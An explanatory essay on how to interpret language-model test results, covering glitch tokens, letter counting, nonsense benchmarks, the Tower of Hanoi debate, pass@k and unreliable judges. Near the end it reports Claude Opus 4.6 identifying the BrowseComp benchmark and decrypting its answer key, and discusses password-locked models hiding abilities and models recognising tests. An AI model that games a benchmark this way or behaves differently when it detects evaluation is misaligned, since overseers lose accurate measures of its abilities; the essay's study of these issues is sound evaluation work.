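A distance near zero means e points in almost the same direction as u. In either kind of model, they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test them with repetitive prompts that would make a normal token very likely to come next. They count a token as undertrained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt. They also ran this check on nearly the whole vocabulary of OLMo, an open model whose training data are public. It confirmed 191 undertrained tokens, 175 of which were already in the 2% shortlist.

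GPT-NeoX 20B was trained on the same data set that its developers used to build its tokeniser, while OLMo reused that tokeniser with different training data. Only 10 of the suspected tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B proved to be undertrained, compared with more than 170 in OLMo. A mismatch between the tokeniser's data and the model's training data would produce this pattern, although the models also differ in other ways.

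Every model that Land and Bartolo tested had some undertrained tokens, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. They could not inspect the embeddings of closed models, so they asked those models to repeat tokens that were likely to be undertrained. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to repeat many of them. GPT-4o's new tokeniser had its own problem tokens, including some that seem to come from Chinese advertisements. Some of the tokens they tried from Claude 2's tokeniser caused trouble in Claude 2.1, but none did in Claude 3.

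OpenAI had apparently patched the original examples in ChatGPT by 14 February 2023, and according to a later review of Rumbelow and Watkins's post, the behaviour is mostly or entirely gone from newer models. But the GPT-4o result suggests that a new tokeniser can remove old problem tokens and introduce others. No comparable survey appears to cover the leading models of 2026.

A failure to repeat one of these strings is weak evidence about a model's ability to repeat text in general. The best control is a string that looks almost the same but splits into different tokens. One reader happened to type "SolidGoldMagiKarp", with a capital K, in a question about Paul Revere, and ChatGPT used the word normally in its reply. This may have happened after the patch, so a proper test would give the same model both spellings on the same day.

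### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

In 2024, many people tested chatbots by asking how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry". The answer is three, but leading models often said two. Undertrained tokens can't explain this, because "strawberry" is a common word.

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is difficult for a language model because tokens don't show spelling. GPT-4's tokeniser splits the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", or treats it as a single token if a space comes before it. The model receives only the tokens' index numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't indicate that the word contains two r's. A model can learn spellings from dictionaries, word games and other text that separates words into letters. But to answer immediately, it has to recall each token's spelling and count the r's without writing anything down. The answer "two" may also be common in training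 data as advice on how to spell the "berry" part.

A chain of thought makes counting letters much easier. If the model first writes "s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y", the letters become separate tokens that it can count one by one. OpenAI used the strawberry question to demonstrate its reasoning model o1-preview in September 2024. A model that can run code can instead count the letters with a one-line program.

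The question is now so well known that the answer "three" may be memorised, so a tester should use other words and letters. To find the cause of an error, the tester can ask about the same word with spaces between its letters. If the model counts correctly only in the spaced version, it has trouble recovering the spelling. If it fails at both, it also has trouble counting.

### The seahorse emoji

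In 2025, users noticed that chatbots behaved oddly when asked for the seahorse emoji, which did not exist in Unicode, the standard that defines emoji. The chatbots typically replied that it existed, produced a tropical fish or a horse, then corrected themselves and tried again, sometimes for dozens of lines.

The first error is a false belief about the world, namely that a seahorse emoji exists. The mistake is understandable, because there are emoji for a dolphin, an octopus and several fish. Many people wrongly remember a seahorse too, so the training data probably contain claims that there is one. As with other false premises, a model that goes along with the request then has to produce some answer.

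The second error comes from the way a model turns its hidden states into tokens. The programmer Theia Vogel examined this in Llama 3.3 70B by translating the hidden states of intermediate layers into the tokens they most resembled. Before the model wrote the emoji, these tokens were "sea", "horse" and the beginning of an emoji. Such a combination would normally produce the right symbol, but no seahorse emoji exists, so the final layer selected the closest match, such as a fish. Once the fish was part of its input, the model could detect the mistake but not delete it, so it wrote a correction and often made the same attempt again.

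The seahorse emoji had a meaning but no symbol to express it, which is roughly the reverse of the problem with "SolidGoldMagikarp", a token with no learned meaning. To separate the two errors, a tester can ask whether an emoji exists in one conversation and ask for the emoji in another. As with nonsense questions, the test needs controls, which here are rare emoji that do exist. It should also include other plausible but missing emoji, since newer models may have learned the answer about the seahorse.

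### Multiple-choice questions without content

Researchers also use meaningless input to measure things other than knowledge or reasoning. EleutherAI's *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* used the strange tokens to help match several versions of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions to their base models. This worked because these versions reacted to the tokens in much the same way as the base models they came from.

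Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, applied the idea to exam formats. Their NonsenseQA contains 1,000 questions, each a string of 5 to 20 random words with four random answers. They marked one answer to each question as correct at random. Unlike BullshitBench's questions, which sound meaningful, these are not sentences. Knowledge can't help a model answer them, so it should score about 25%.

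The prompt began with five solved examples. In the main test, Nowak and colleagues put the correct answer in the same position in the examples and the test questions, so if the examples all had the answer C, the answer to the next question was C too. They also tried replacing the letters A to D with dashes, so that the model had to write out its chosen answer in full. A small language model then matched the reply to the most similar option. The table shows the average accuracy of four of the 13 open models across different positions of the correct answer.

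| Model | Lettered options, answer with a letter | Dashes, answer in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.4% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% | 35.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 26.8% |

GPT-OSS often referred to the earlier answers in its reasoning, which was sensible because their pattern was the only useful information in the prompt. The high scores therefore show only that the format allowed the model to succeed without understanding a question, not that it was confused. Requiring a full answer reduced the effect more than removing the letters did.

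The paper's detailed results also give the DeepSeek model a score of 76.0% for the original order of the answers. This figure is hard to accept, because no pattern in the examples could predict a randomly chosen answer. It also conflicts with the paper's appendix, which gives scores of around 25% for all models in that order.

The effect also appears on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the DeepSeek model scored from 42.9% to 70.8% with lettered options, depending on how the answers were arranged. With dashes and full answers, its scores stayed between 51.2% and 53.4%. But a high score on NonsenseQA doesn't mean a model relies on the same shortcut when it knows the answer. Qwen3-14B scored 81.1% on NonsenseQA, yet the new format lowered its average on school science questions only from 97.7% to 95.2%. The NonsenseQA score is a baseline for what the format makes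 possible, and a tester can't simply subtract it from a real score.

### Models that agree on invented facts

Some meaningless questions look ordinary. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects from physics to religion. One question was about which two particles take part in the "Peterson interaction", which does not exist. The model that wrote each question also chose its correct answer. Other models, and fresh copies of the same model, then tried to answer it with the options shuffled.

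The answering models chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. This rose to 86% when the writer first wrote a paragraph about the invented concept and based its question on it, even though the answering models never saw the paragraph. On the direct questions, models tended to do best when they or a model from the same family had written the question.

The options contained clues to some of the answers. In most models' paragraph-based questions, the intended answer was the longest option more than half the time. The researchers also guessed the answers to 340 questions and got 35% of the direct ones and 55% of the paragraph-based ones right. Clues that people can notice therefore explain part of the result, but not all. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models share a common "imagination" because their training is so similar. A model that has learned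 what textbook answers usually look like could recognise another model's imitation of one.

The score leaves out refusals, which are arguably the best replies to these questions. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44% of the direct questions, and chose the intended option in about 60% of those. If refusals had counted as wrong, its score would have been close to chance. The models were better at recognising that a concept was fictional when asked directly than when given four options, so the multiple-choice format itself made them more likely to answer.

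Two models can agree on facts that one of them has just invented, so their agreement is weak evidence that an answer is true. This result also supports the similarity objection to tests of self-prediction.

### Gibberish in the system prompt

Meaningless text can even improve a model's score. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) searched for system prompts unrelated to the task that raised accuracy. A language model wrote 24 candidates, and the researchers kept the five best, had the model produce variations, and repeated this for three rounds. They then tested the best prompt on questions not used in the search.

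In one version, the prompts consisted mostly of digits, punctuation and unpronounceable strings of consonants, with just enough English to specify the format of the final answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 55.2% with these prompts. It scored 41.1% with the best of seven standard prompts, which included one asking for step-by-step reasoning.

The other three models showed no clear gain. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 29.3% with gibberish and 36.7% with the best standard prompt, Llama-3.2-1B scored 29.3% and 40.0%, and OLMo-3-7B scored 35.6% and 34.4%. The test was also small. The standard-prompt scores are all consistent with a 90-question test, so the larger Qwen model's 14-point gain amounts to about 13 questions.

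The standard prompts may have lowered the scores. On GSM8K's school mathematics questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored between 47% and 83% with these prompts and 92% with a readable but irrelevant one. Since the model could solve 92% of the problems, a score of 47% doesn't reflect a lack of arithmetic ability. The model may have run out of space before finishing or given its answer in a form that the scoring program did not recognise. Batorski and colleagues did not test these explanations for the gibberish prompts. A tester could check them by reading the failed replies and by running the English formatting instructions without the gibberish.

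Gibberish was much less useful for producing a specific behaviour. A readable but irrelevant prompt made Qwen3.5-27B choose option A 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. Random consonants contain no physics or chemistry, so they can't have taught the model anything it needed for the science questions. If the gain on GPQA is real, the model could already do better than its results with standard prompts suggested.

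## What a failure shows and what a success shows

In July 2020, Gwern reminded GPT-3 users that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He wrote that when GPT-3 failed, he almost always found a prompt and settings that worked, so the failure had been his own. *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, an essay from the dispute over the model's answers to silly questions, makes the same point, noting that a slightly different prompt can get much better results.

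The maxim fits many tests, but it isn't a general rule. How strong a result is as evidence depends on how often models with the ability would produce it, compared with models without it.

### The maxim as a likelihood ratio

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack some ability, and asks it one question with a bare prompt. In this invented example, models with the ability fail 70% of the time, often because they misread the request, and models without it fail 95% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model lacks the ability after a failure is

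0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%,

and the probability that it has the ability after a pass is

0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 86%.

The tester's estimate barely moves from 50% after the failure but moves a long way after the pass, which is consistent with Gwern's maxim. The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, for the failure and 0.30 / 0.05 = 6 for the pass.

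Other tests have different ratios. The table adds a test with a better prompt, which models with the ability fail only 10% of the time, and a two-option question, which models without the ability pass half the time by guessing.

| Test | Able models fail | Unable models fail | Probability of inability after a failure | Probability of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 70% | 95% | 58% | 86% |
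| Better prompt | 10% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| Two-option question | 10% | 50% | 83% | 64% |

With the better prompt, a failure is strong evidence of inability, though still not proof. With the two-option question, the maxim is reversed, because a failure is more informative than a pass. A model that lacks the ability can pass by guessing, by having memorised the answer, or by rejecting everything odd, as Davis suspected GPT-3 of doing with nonsense questions. On NonsenseQA, a model could choose the "right" answers to strings of random words by copying the position of earlier answers.

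Testers can only estimate these rates. The baseline gives the pass rate of models without the ability. To estimate how often models with the ability fail, a tester can try the same prompt on a similar task the model is known to manage. If the model fails that too, the prompt probably caused the failures.

Repeated failures strengthen the evidence of inability only if they have separate causes. If ten failures with the bare prompt were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be about 21, enough to put the probability of inability at 95%. But ten runs of one misleading prompt mostly repeat the same evidence. A commenter in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, an online discussion of casual experiments, gives an extreme case. At temperature zero, a prompt whose most probable continuation is wrong will produce the wrong answer every time. Sampling several answers at a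 higher temperature and ranking them might produce the right one almost always.

### Counting attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Testers have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts. The usual method, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for programming tests, takes n attempts of which c succeeded and calculates

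pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a model succeeds on 2 of 10 attempts, and the tester wants to know pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them include neither success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 78%. Using 20% as p in the first formula gives only 67%. This estimate is too low on average, because underestimating p lowers the result more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it.

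Like any other score, a high pass@k should be compared with a baseline. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random each time has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. Pass@k is most useful for tasks such as programming or proofs, where guessing almost never works and someone can check which attempt succeeded.

When no attempt succeeds, the tester can still calculate how high the success rate might be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

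(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a problem, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 31% for 8 attempts, 11% for 25 and 3% for 100. For large n, the bound is about 3/n. A model that has failed eight times may therefore still solve the problem on almost a third of its attempts. Even a 3% success rate can matter, since a user who makes 100 attempts and can recognise a correct answer has a 95% chance of getting one.

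The bound also depends on whether the tester repeated one problem or tried many. A hundred failures on one problem put an upper bound on the model's success rate on that problem. With one failure on each of 100 problems, the bound applies only to the average success rate on problems of that kind, so the model might still solve a few others every time.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) drew one of the best-known conclusions from failures. They used four puzzles that can be made longer without changing their rules. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving N disks takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

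The models had to write out every move in a single reply, without tools. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues took 25 samples at each size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk puzzle. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy then fell to nearly zero. Around the same point they began to write less reasoning, although most were far below their token limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' ability to reason does not generalise beyond a certain complexity, and suggested that current methods may be running into fundamental barriers.

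Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiment instead in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply he says Claude Opus mostly wrote. At about ten tokens per move, listing the Tower of Hanoi solution takes around 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens could not list the solution for 13. Lawsen also quotes output in which a model stopped partway through the list to keep its answer from getting too long.

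These objections can't explain the failures at eight disks, where the full list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed long before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also answered that the first wrong move usually comes early, for instance around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list incomplete, but it wouldn't produce an illegal move.

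Lawsen's second objection was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. With a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the original experiment counted every failure to solve it as a mistake. The models should have objected that it was impossible, as they should object to a false premise. Lawsen writes that models lost points for correctly recognising that the puzzle had no solution, but he doesn't report how often this happened. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that most of their models had already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 crossings.

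Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. Their success shows that they knew the method, or at least a program for it. It's weak evidence that they could work out a method for themselves, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise in textbooks. A tester could learn more from a success by changing a rule so that the textbook program no longer works.

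### What the replication kept

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long replies, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies taking turns had trouble with as few as four disks and often moved the same disks back and forth endlessly. Output length therefore doesn't explain all the failures.

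Their River Crossing results looked very different from Apple's. When they used only solvable puzzles, Gemini reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that held three.

The success with 100 pairs needs careful interpretation, because a boat for four makes the puzzle easy. Two complete pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the same two steps repeat until everyone is across. Nobody is separated from their agent, so the model doesn't have to search for a solution and only has to produce 197 crossings in a regular pattern. The result shows that the model doesn't always fail when the answer is long. With five pairs and a boat for three, most crossings lead to a dead end or break the rule, and the model has to find one of the few sequences that work.

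Each configuration had only ten trials. If Gemini failed all ten at some size, its true success rate there could still be as high as 26%.

### Why accuracy can fall so suddenly

A small chance of error on each move can make a model's accuracy fall suddenly as a puzzle gets longer, even if the model hasn't reached the limit of its reasoning. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. If a model has the same chance of getting each move right, an extra disk roughly squares its chance of solving the puzzle, so a score of 50% falls to 25% with one more disk and about 6% with two.

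Real errors don't follow such a simple pattern. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a fixed, independent chance of error per token fits the data badly. They suggest that small inaccuracies in how the network attends to earlier tokens build up over a long text until they push it to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two main parameters, a noise rate r and the number q of plausible directions for an error. With q = 2, it becomes

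accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares the two patterns, using invented values of a 0.5% chance of error per move for the first and r = 0.00005 for the second.

| Disks | Moves | Same chance of error on every move | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% | 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 73% | 99% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% | 26% |
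| 9 | 511 | 8% | 7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1% | 2% |

In the last column, accuracy falls from 99% to 26% with only two more disks, although the imaginary model still solves the puzzle in the same way. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight repetitive tasks with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula usually fitted well, but it deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses.

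In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) report similar sudden drops on nine puzzles, with newer models that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They expected accuracy to decline gradually if a model was using genuine algorithmic reasoning and to collapse if it was matching patterns. But the shape of the curve can't distinguish the two, because, as the table shows, a model could follow the right algorithm throughout and its accuracy could still collapse through small slips. Their threshold can't distinguish them either, because they place it where accuracy falls most steeply, and every falling curve has such a point.

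Shojaee and colleagues' strongest evidence is where the errors happened. With 10 disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 moves before its first mistake, but with 12 disks it failed before move 50. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the same 1,023 moves that solve the puzzle for 10. If the model was following that solution, it failed sooner on the same moves because the task was longer. A gradual build-up of errors doesn't easily explain this. The model may have reasoned less carefully when the list was longer, which would fit the fall in reasoning tokens. This supports the claim that the model applied its method inconsistently, though the evidence comes from only one model from early 2025.

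Checking the position after every move could show more about why a model fails. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and has them write out both the next move and the position it leads to. A model that picks the wrong move from a correctly recorded position has failed to apply the strategy. One that picks the right move but records the wrong position has lost track of the disks. In another version, the model sees only the current position and makes one move at a time, so earlier text can't confuse it.

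### With and without tools

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compare their test to a mathematics exam where students must integrate by hand, because the teacher wants to assess understanding and already knows the answers. The comparison is reasonable for a test of whether a model can carry out many steps unaided, but less convincing for a test of understanding, since a student who knows how to integrate could still make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 lines of working.

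Tools still make a large difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems of adjustable depth. Without tools, each model solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127. At a depth of 255, one model solved one problem and the other solved none, about as many as a trivial strategy would. When the models could write and run code, the score at large depths was 44 out of 50.

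The gain from working as an agent varies with the model. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) compared direct answers with agents that could check and revise their work over many steps. One model without internal reasoning gained 30 percentage points as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking gained only 4.8, from 28.6% to 33.3%, solving four more of the 84 puzzles.

### Competence and performance

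Linguists have long distinguished competence (what someone knows about a language) from performance (how they use it on a particular occasion). A speaker who gets lost in a long sentence hasn't forgotten the grammar. In 2020 the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may fail because of limits unrelated to the ability being tested, so he recommended giving people and machines similar limits, or adapting the task to each.

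Earlier research had found that people handled sentences with several nested clauses more reliably than language models did, but the people had received instructions and training and the models had not. In 2022, Andrew Lampinen gave large models a simple prompt, with much less material than the people had received, and the models did better than the people. He also found that the people might initially have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences.

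By the same reasoning, a fair Tower of Hanoi test would include people who write out hundreds of moves without touching any disks. Shojaee and colleagues had no such control. If most people also made a mistake before move 255, few would conclude that people can't reason.

But the distinction between knowing and doing can also be used to excuse failures, and a user gets only the model's performance. Someone who needs a list of 255 correct moves isn't helped by the model's knowledge of the method. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this gap for theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others believe, and separates three possible causes. A model may lack the ability, it may have the ability but use it only when the prompt calls for it, or its hidden states may contain the relevant information without affecting what it does.

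Different causes of failure predict different results. If prompts that explicitly ask about other people's beliefs improve a model's choices, as some experiments have found, the model had the ability but didn't use it unprompted. *Agentic Large Language Models* proposes changing the beliefs represented inside a model while it plays Hanabi, to test whether they affect its actions. In this cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own, so they have to consider what the others know. If the model's moves change in the expected way, the represented beliefs influence its play.

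### Can anyone show that a model lacks an ability?

If every failure could be blamed on the prompt, a defender of the model could always ask for one more attempt, and no number of failures would support the claim that the model can't do a task.

A person who keeps improving a prompt contributes their own understanding of the task, as nost (2021) points out in *larger language models may disappoint you*, a draft essay that its author no longer fully endorsed. The test then measures the person and the model together. Testers may also put more work into prompts for a large, impressive model than for a small one, which makes the large model look better by comparison.

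nost prefers tests that give a model a direct reason to show what it can do, much as a researcher puts food at the end of a maze for a mouse. For a language model, this can mean finetuning on the task. GPT-3 with examples in its prompt did about as well on most tasks as a finetuned model 500 times smaller, so either prompting had hidden much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added surprisingly little. But finetuning can teach a skill as well as reveal it. A tester can look at how much training was necessary, and give the same training to a model that almost certainly lacks the skill. If that model learns just as quickly, the training probably taught it.

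In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues measured how well elicitation works by hiding abilities in models. They trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password. Experiments like this can estimate how often models fail at tasks they are able to do, which a tester needs to know to interpret a failure. But an ability hidden with a password may be easier to recover than one that has never been connected to the right kind of prompt.

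The best answer to the objection is to replace "the model can't solve this problem" with a narrower claim, such as "the model solved it in none of 100 attempts with this prompt, these tools and this many tokens, so its success rate under those conditions is probably below 3%." Repeating the test could refute this claim, but a success with another harness wouldn't. For example, GPT-5.4 wrote no working Whitespace programs without tools, and that result still held after it solved all 80 problems as an agent.

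The right amount of testing effort depends on how people will use the result. A company that plans to give a model to ordinary customers needs to know how it does with ordinary prompts. Someone who wants to rule out a dangerous ability has to allow for users who will spend weeks on prompts, tools and finetuning. A tester can plot the score against effort. If the score is still rising when testing ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

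A tester who tries several prompts and reports the best one's score should choose the prompt on one set of questions and measure its score on another. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and the tester tries each on the same 50 questions. If the errors are independent, the best prompt will score about 63% by luck alone.

### Hand-picked examples

People rarely post a model's ordinary replies. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* describes how selection builds up during casual use. A user can retry until a good reply appears, cut off the boring part, and share only the best transcripts. Readers then pass on the most striking of those, and critics select failures in the same way.

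If a model gives a brilliant reply once in 100 attempts, then 300 people who each try once have a 95% chance of getting at least one. A model that is brilliant half the time would almost certainly produce one too, so readers can't tell from one such transcript which model they have. The same arithmetic applies to absurd replies, so a single mistake by a model that millions of people use shows very little about how often it makes mistakes.

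One commenter in that discussion replied that bad prompts distort results far more than selection does. Selection can make a reply that appears once in 100 attempts look typical, but a bad prompt can make a normally reliable answer almost impossible to get. This is a fair point about abilities that a model can't fake, since a hand-picked proof of an open conjecture is still a proof, however many attempts came before it. Selection matters much more when measuring a model's reliability, or when a lucky guess could look like a success.

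Other commenters suggested that testers keep every reply, report how many times they retried, include some of the failures and try several wordings of the same prompt. A failure rate from all the attempts is much more useful than a screenshot.

### Probes that become famous

Good probes are especially prone to contamination, because people discuss them online, often with the correct answer.

Comparing models with people can separate the effect of a test's difficulty from the effect of having seen its questions in training. Shojaee and colleagues compared results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exam, which suggests that it was slightly easier, but the models did worse on it, possibly because the 2024 questions had entered their training data. The comparison is indirect, because the people who sat the exam may have differed between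 the two years.

Exposure may also explain why the same models could make 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that long River Crossing solutions are rare on the web. They chose the puzzles partly to avoid contamination, but the Tower of Hanoi is one of the most familiar puzzles in computer science. Adding disks makes the answer longer, but the familiar method still works.

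The most direct remedy for contamination is to use new questions, which some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, release every month. The gap between a model's scores on old and new questions then roughly measures contamination, if people who have seen neither set find both equally hard.

### Judges that nobody has checked

When a judge model grades the replies, some apparent successes and failures are grading mistakes. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on 350 pairs of replies to difficult questions about general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. One reply in each pair was objectively right and the other was subtly wrong. Many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than random guessing.

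The test was deliberately hard. GPT-4o wrote both replies in each pair, and Tan and colleagues kept only questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. This kept differences in style small, but it may have made the test especially hard for GPT-4o itself. The result shouldn't be read as the error rate of judges in general.

Tan and colleagues also showed the judge each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory verdicts as wrong. Without this check, a judge that always picked the first reply could look competent if the right replies came first more often. Their automatic checking programs marked some correct replies as wrong because of small differences in format, so they had a second model check the answers and removed the cases where the program and the model disagreed.

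Judge errors matter most when real successes are rare. Let π be the true success rate, s the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong replies that it accepts by mistake. The judge will report a success rate of

sπ + f(1 − π).

Suppose a model solves 2% of a set of difficult problems, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct replies and 10% of its wrong ones. The reported success rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98 = 11.6%, almost six times the true rate. Only about 16% of the reported successes are real, so a tester who relied on the judge would mostly be counting the judge's mistakes as evidence of ability.

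If people grade a random sample of the replies, the tester can estimate s and f and correct the result:

π = (reported rate − f) / (s − f).

In the example, this gives (0.116 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 2%. But with so few real successes, even a small error in f changes the corrected rate a lot. If the tester estimated f as 8% instead of 10%, the corrected rate would be 4.4%. When successes are rare, it's safer to have a person, or a program that runs the answer, check every one.

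### Models that recognise a test

Few people ask a chatbot about Brainfuck programs, farmers with a single goat or how many eyes a foot has unless they are testing it. The more unusual a probe is, the more it may look like a test, and a model may then behave differently than it would with an ordinary user.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and others from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, while a group of people reached 0.92. The models were better at recognising tests of agents than tests in a chat. The result shows that models could recognise a test when asked directly, but not that they did so unprompted or changed their behaviour.

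In March 2026, Anthropic described a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was searching the web to answer questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find. After many failed searches, the model suspected that a question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence of the search skill that BrowseComp is supposed to measure, although finding the key took considerable skill of another kind.

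Recognising a familiar type of test can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Psychologists test theory of mind with stories in which someone holds a false belief, for instance because another person moved an object while they were away. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites research in which models applied false-belief reasoning even to stories where the person's belief was true. The paper suggests that models may use what they know about beliefs only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If so, a model could pass the standard test and still overlook a user's false belief in an ordinary conversation.

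A tester can check for this by putting the same problem in two settings, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like everyday use. For example, the nonsense question about "Fiduciary Intensity" could appear on its own or in the middle of a long email about a real board meeting. In a separate conversation, the tester can ask the model which version looks more like a test. If the model objects to the nonsense only in the version that looks like a test, its score on the isolated question overestimates how often it will warn a user. The nonsense may also be harder to notice in a long email, so the tester needs a third version that is as long as the email but still looks like an exam.
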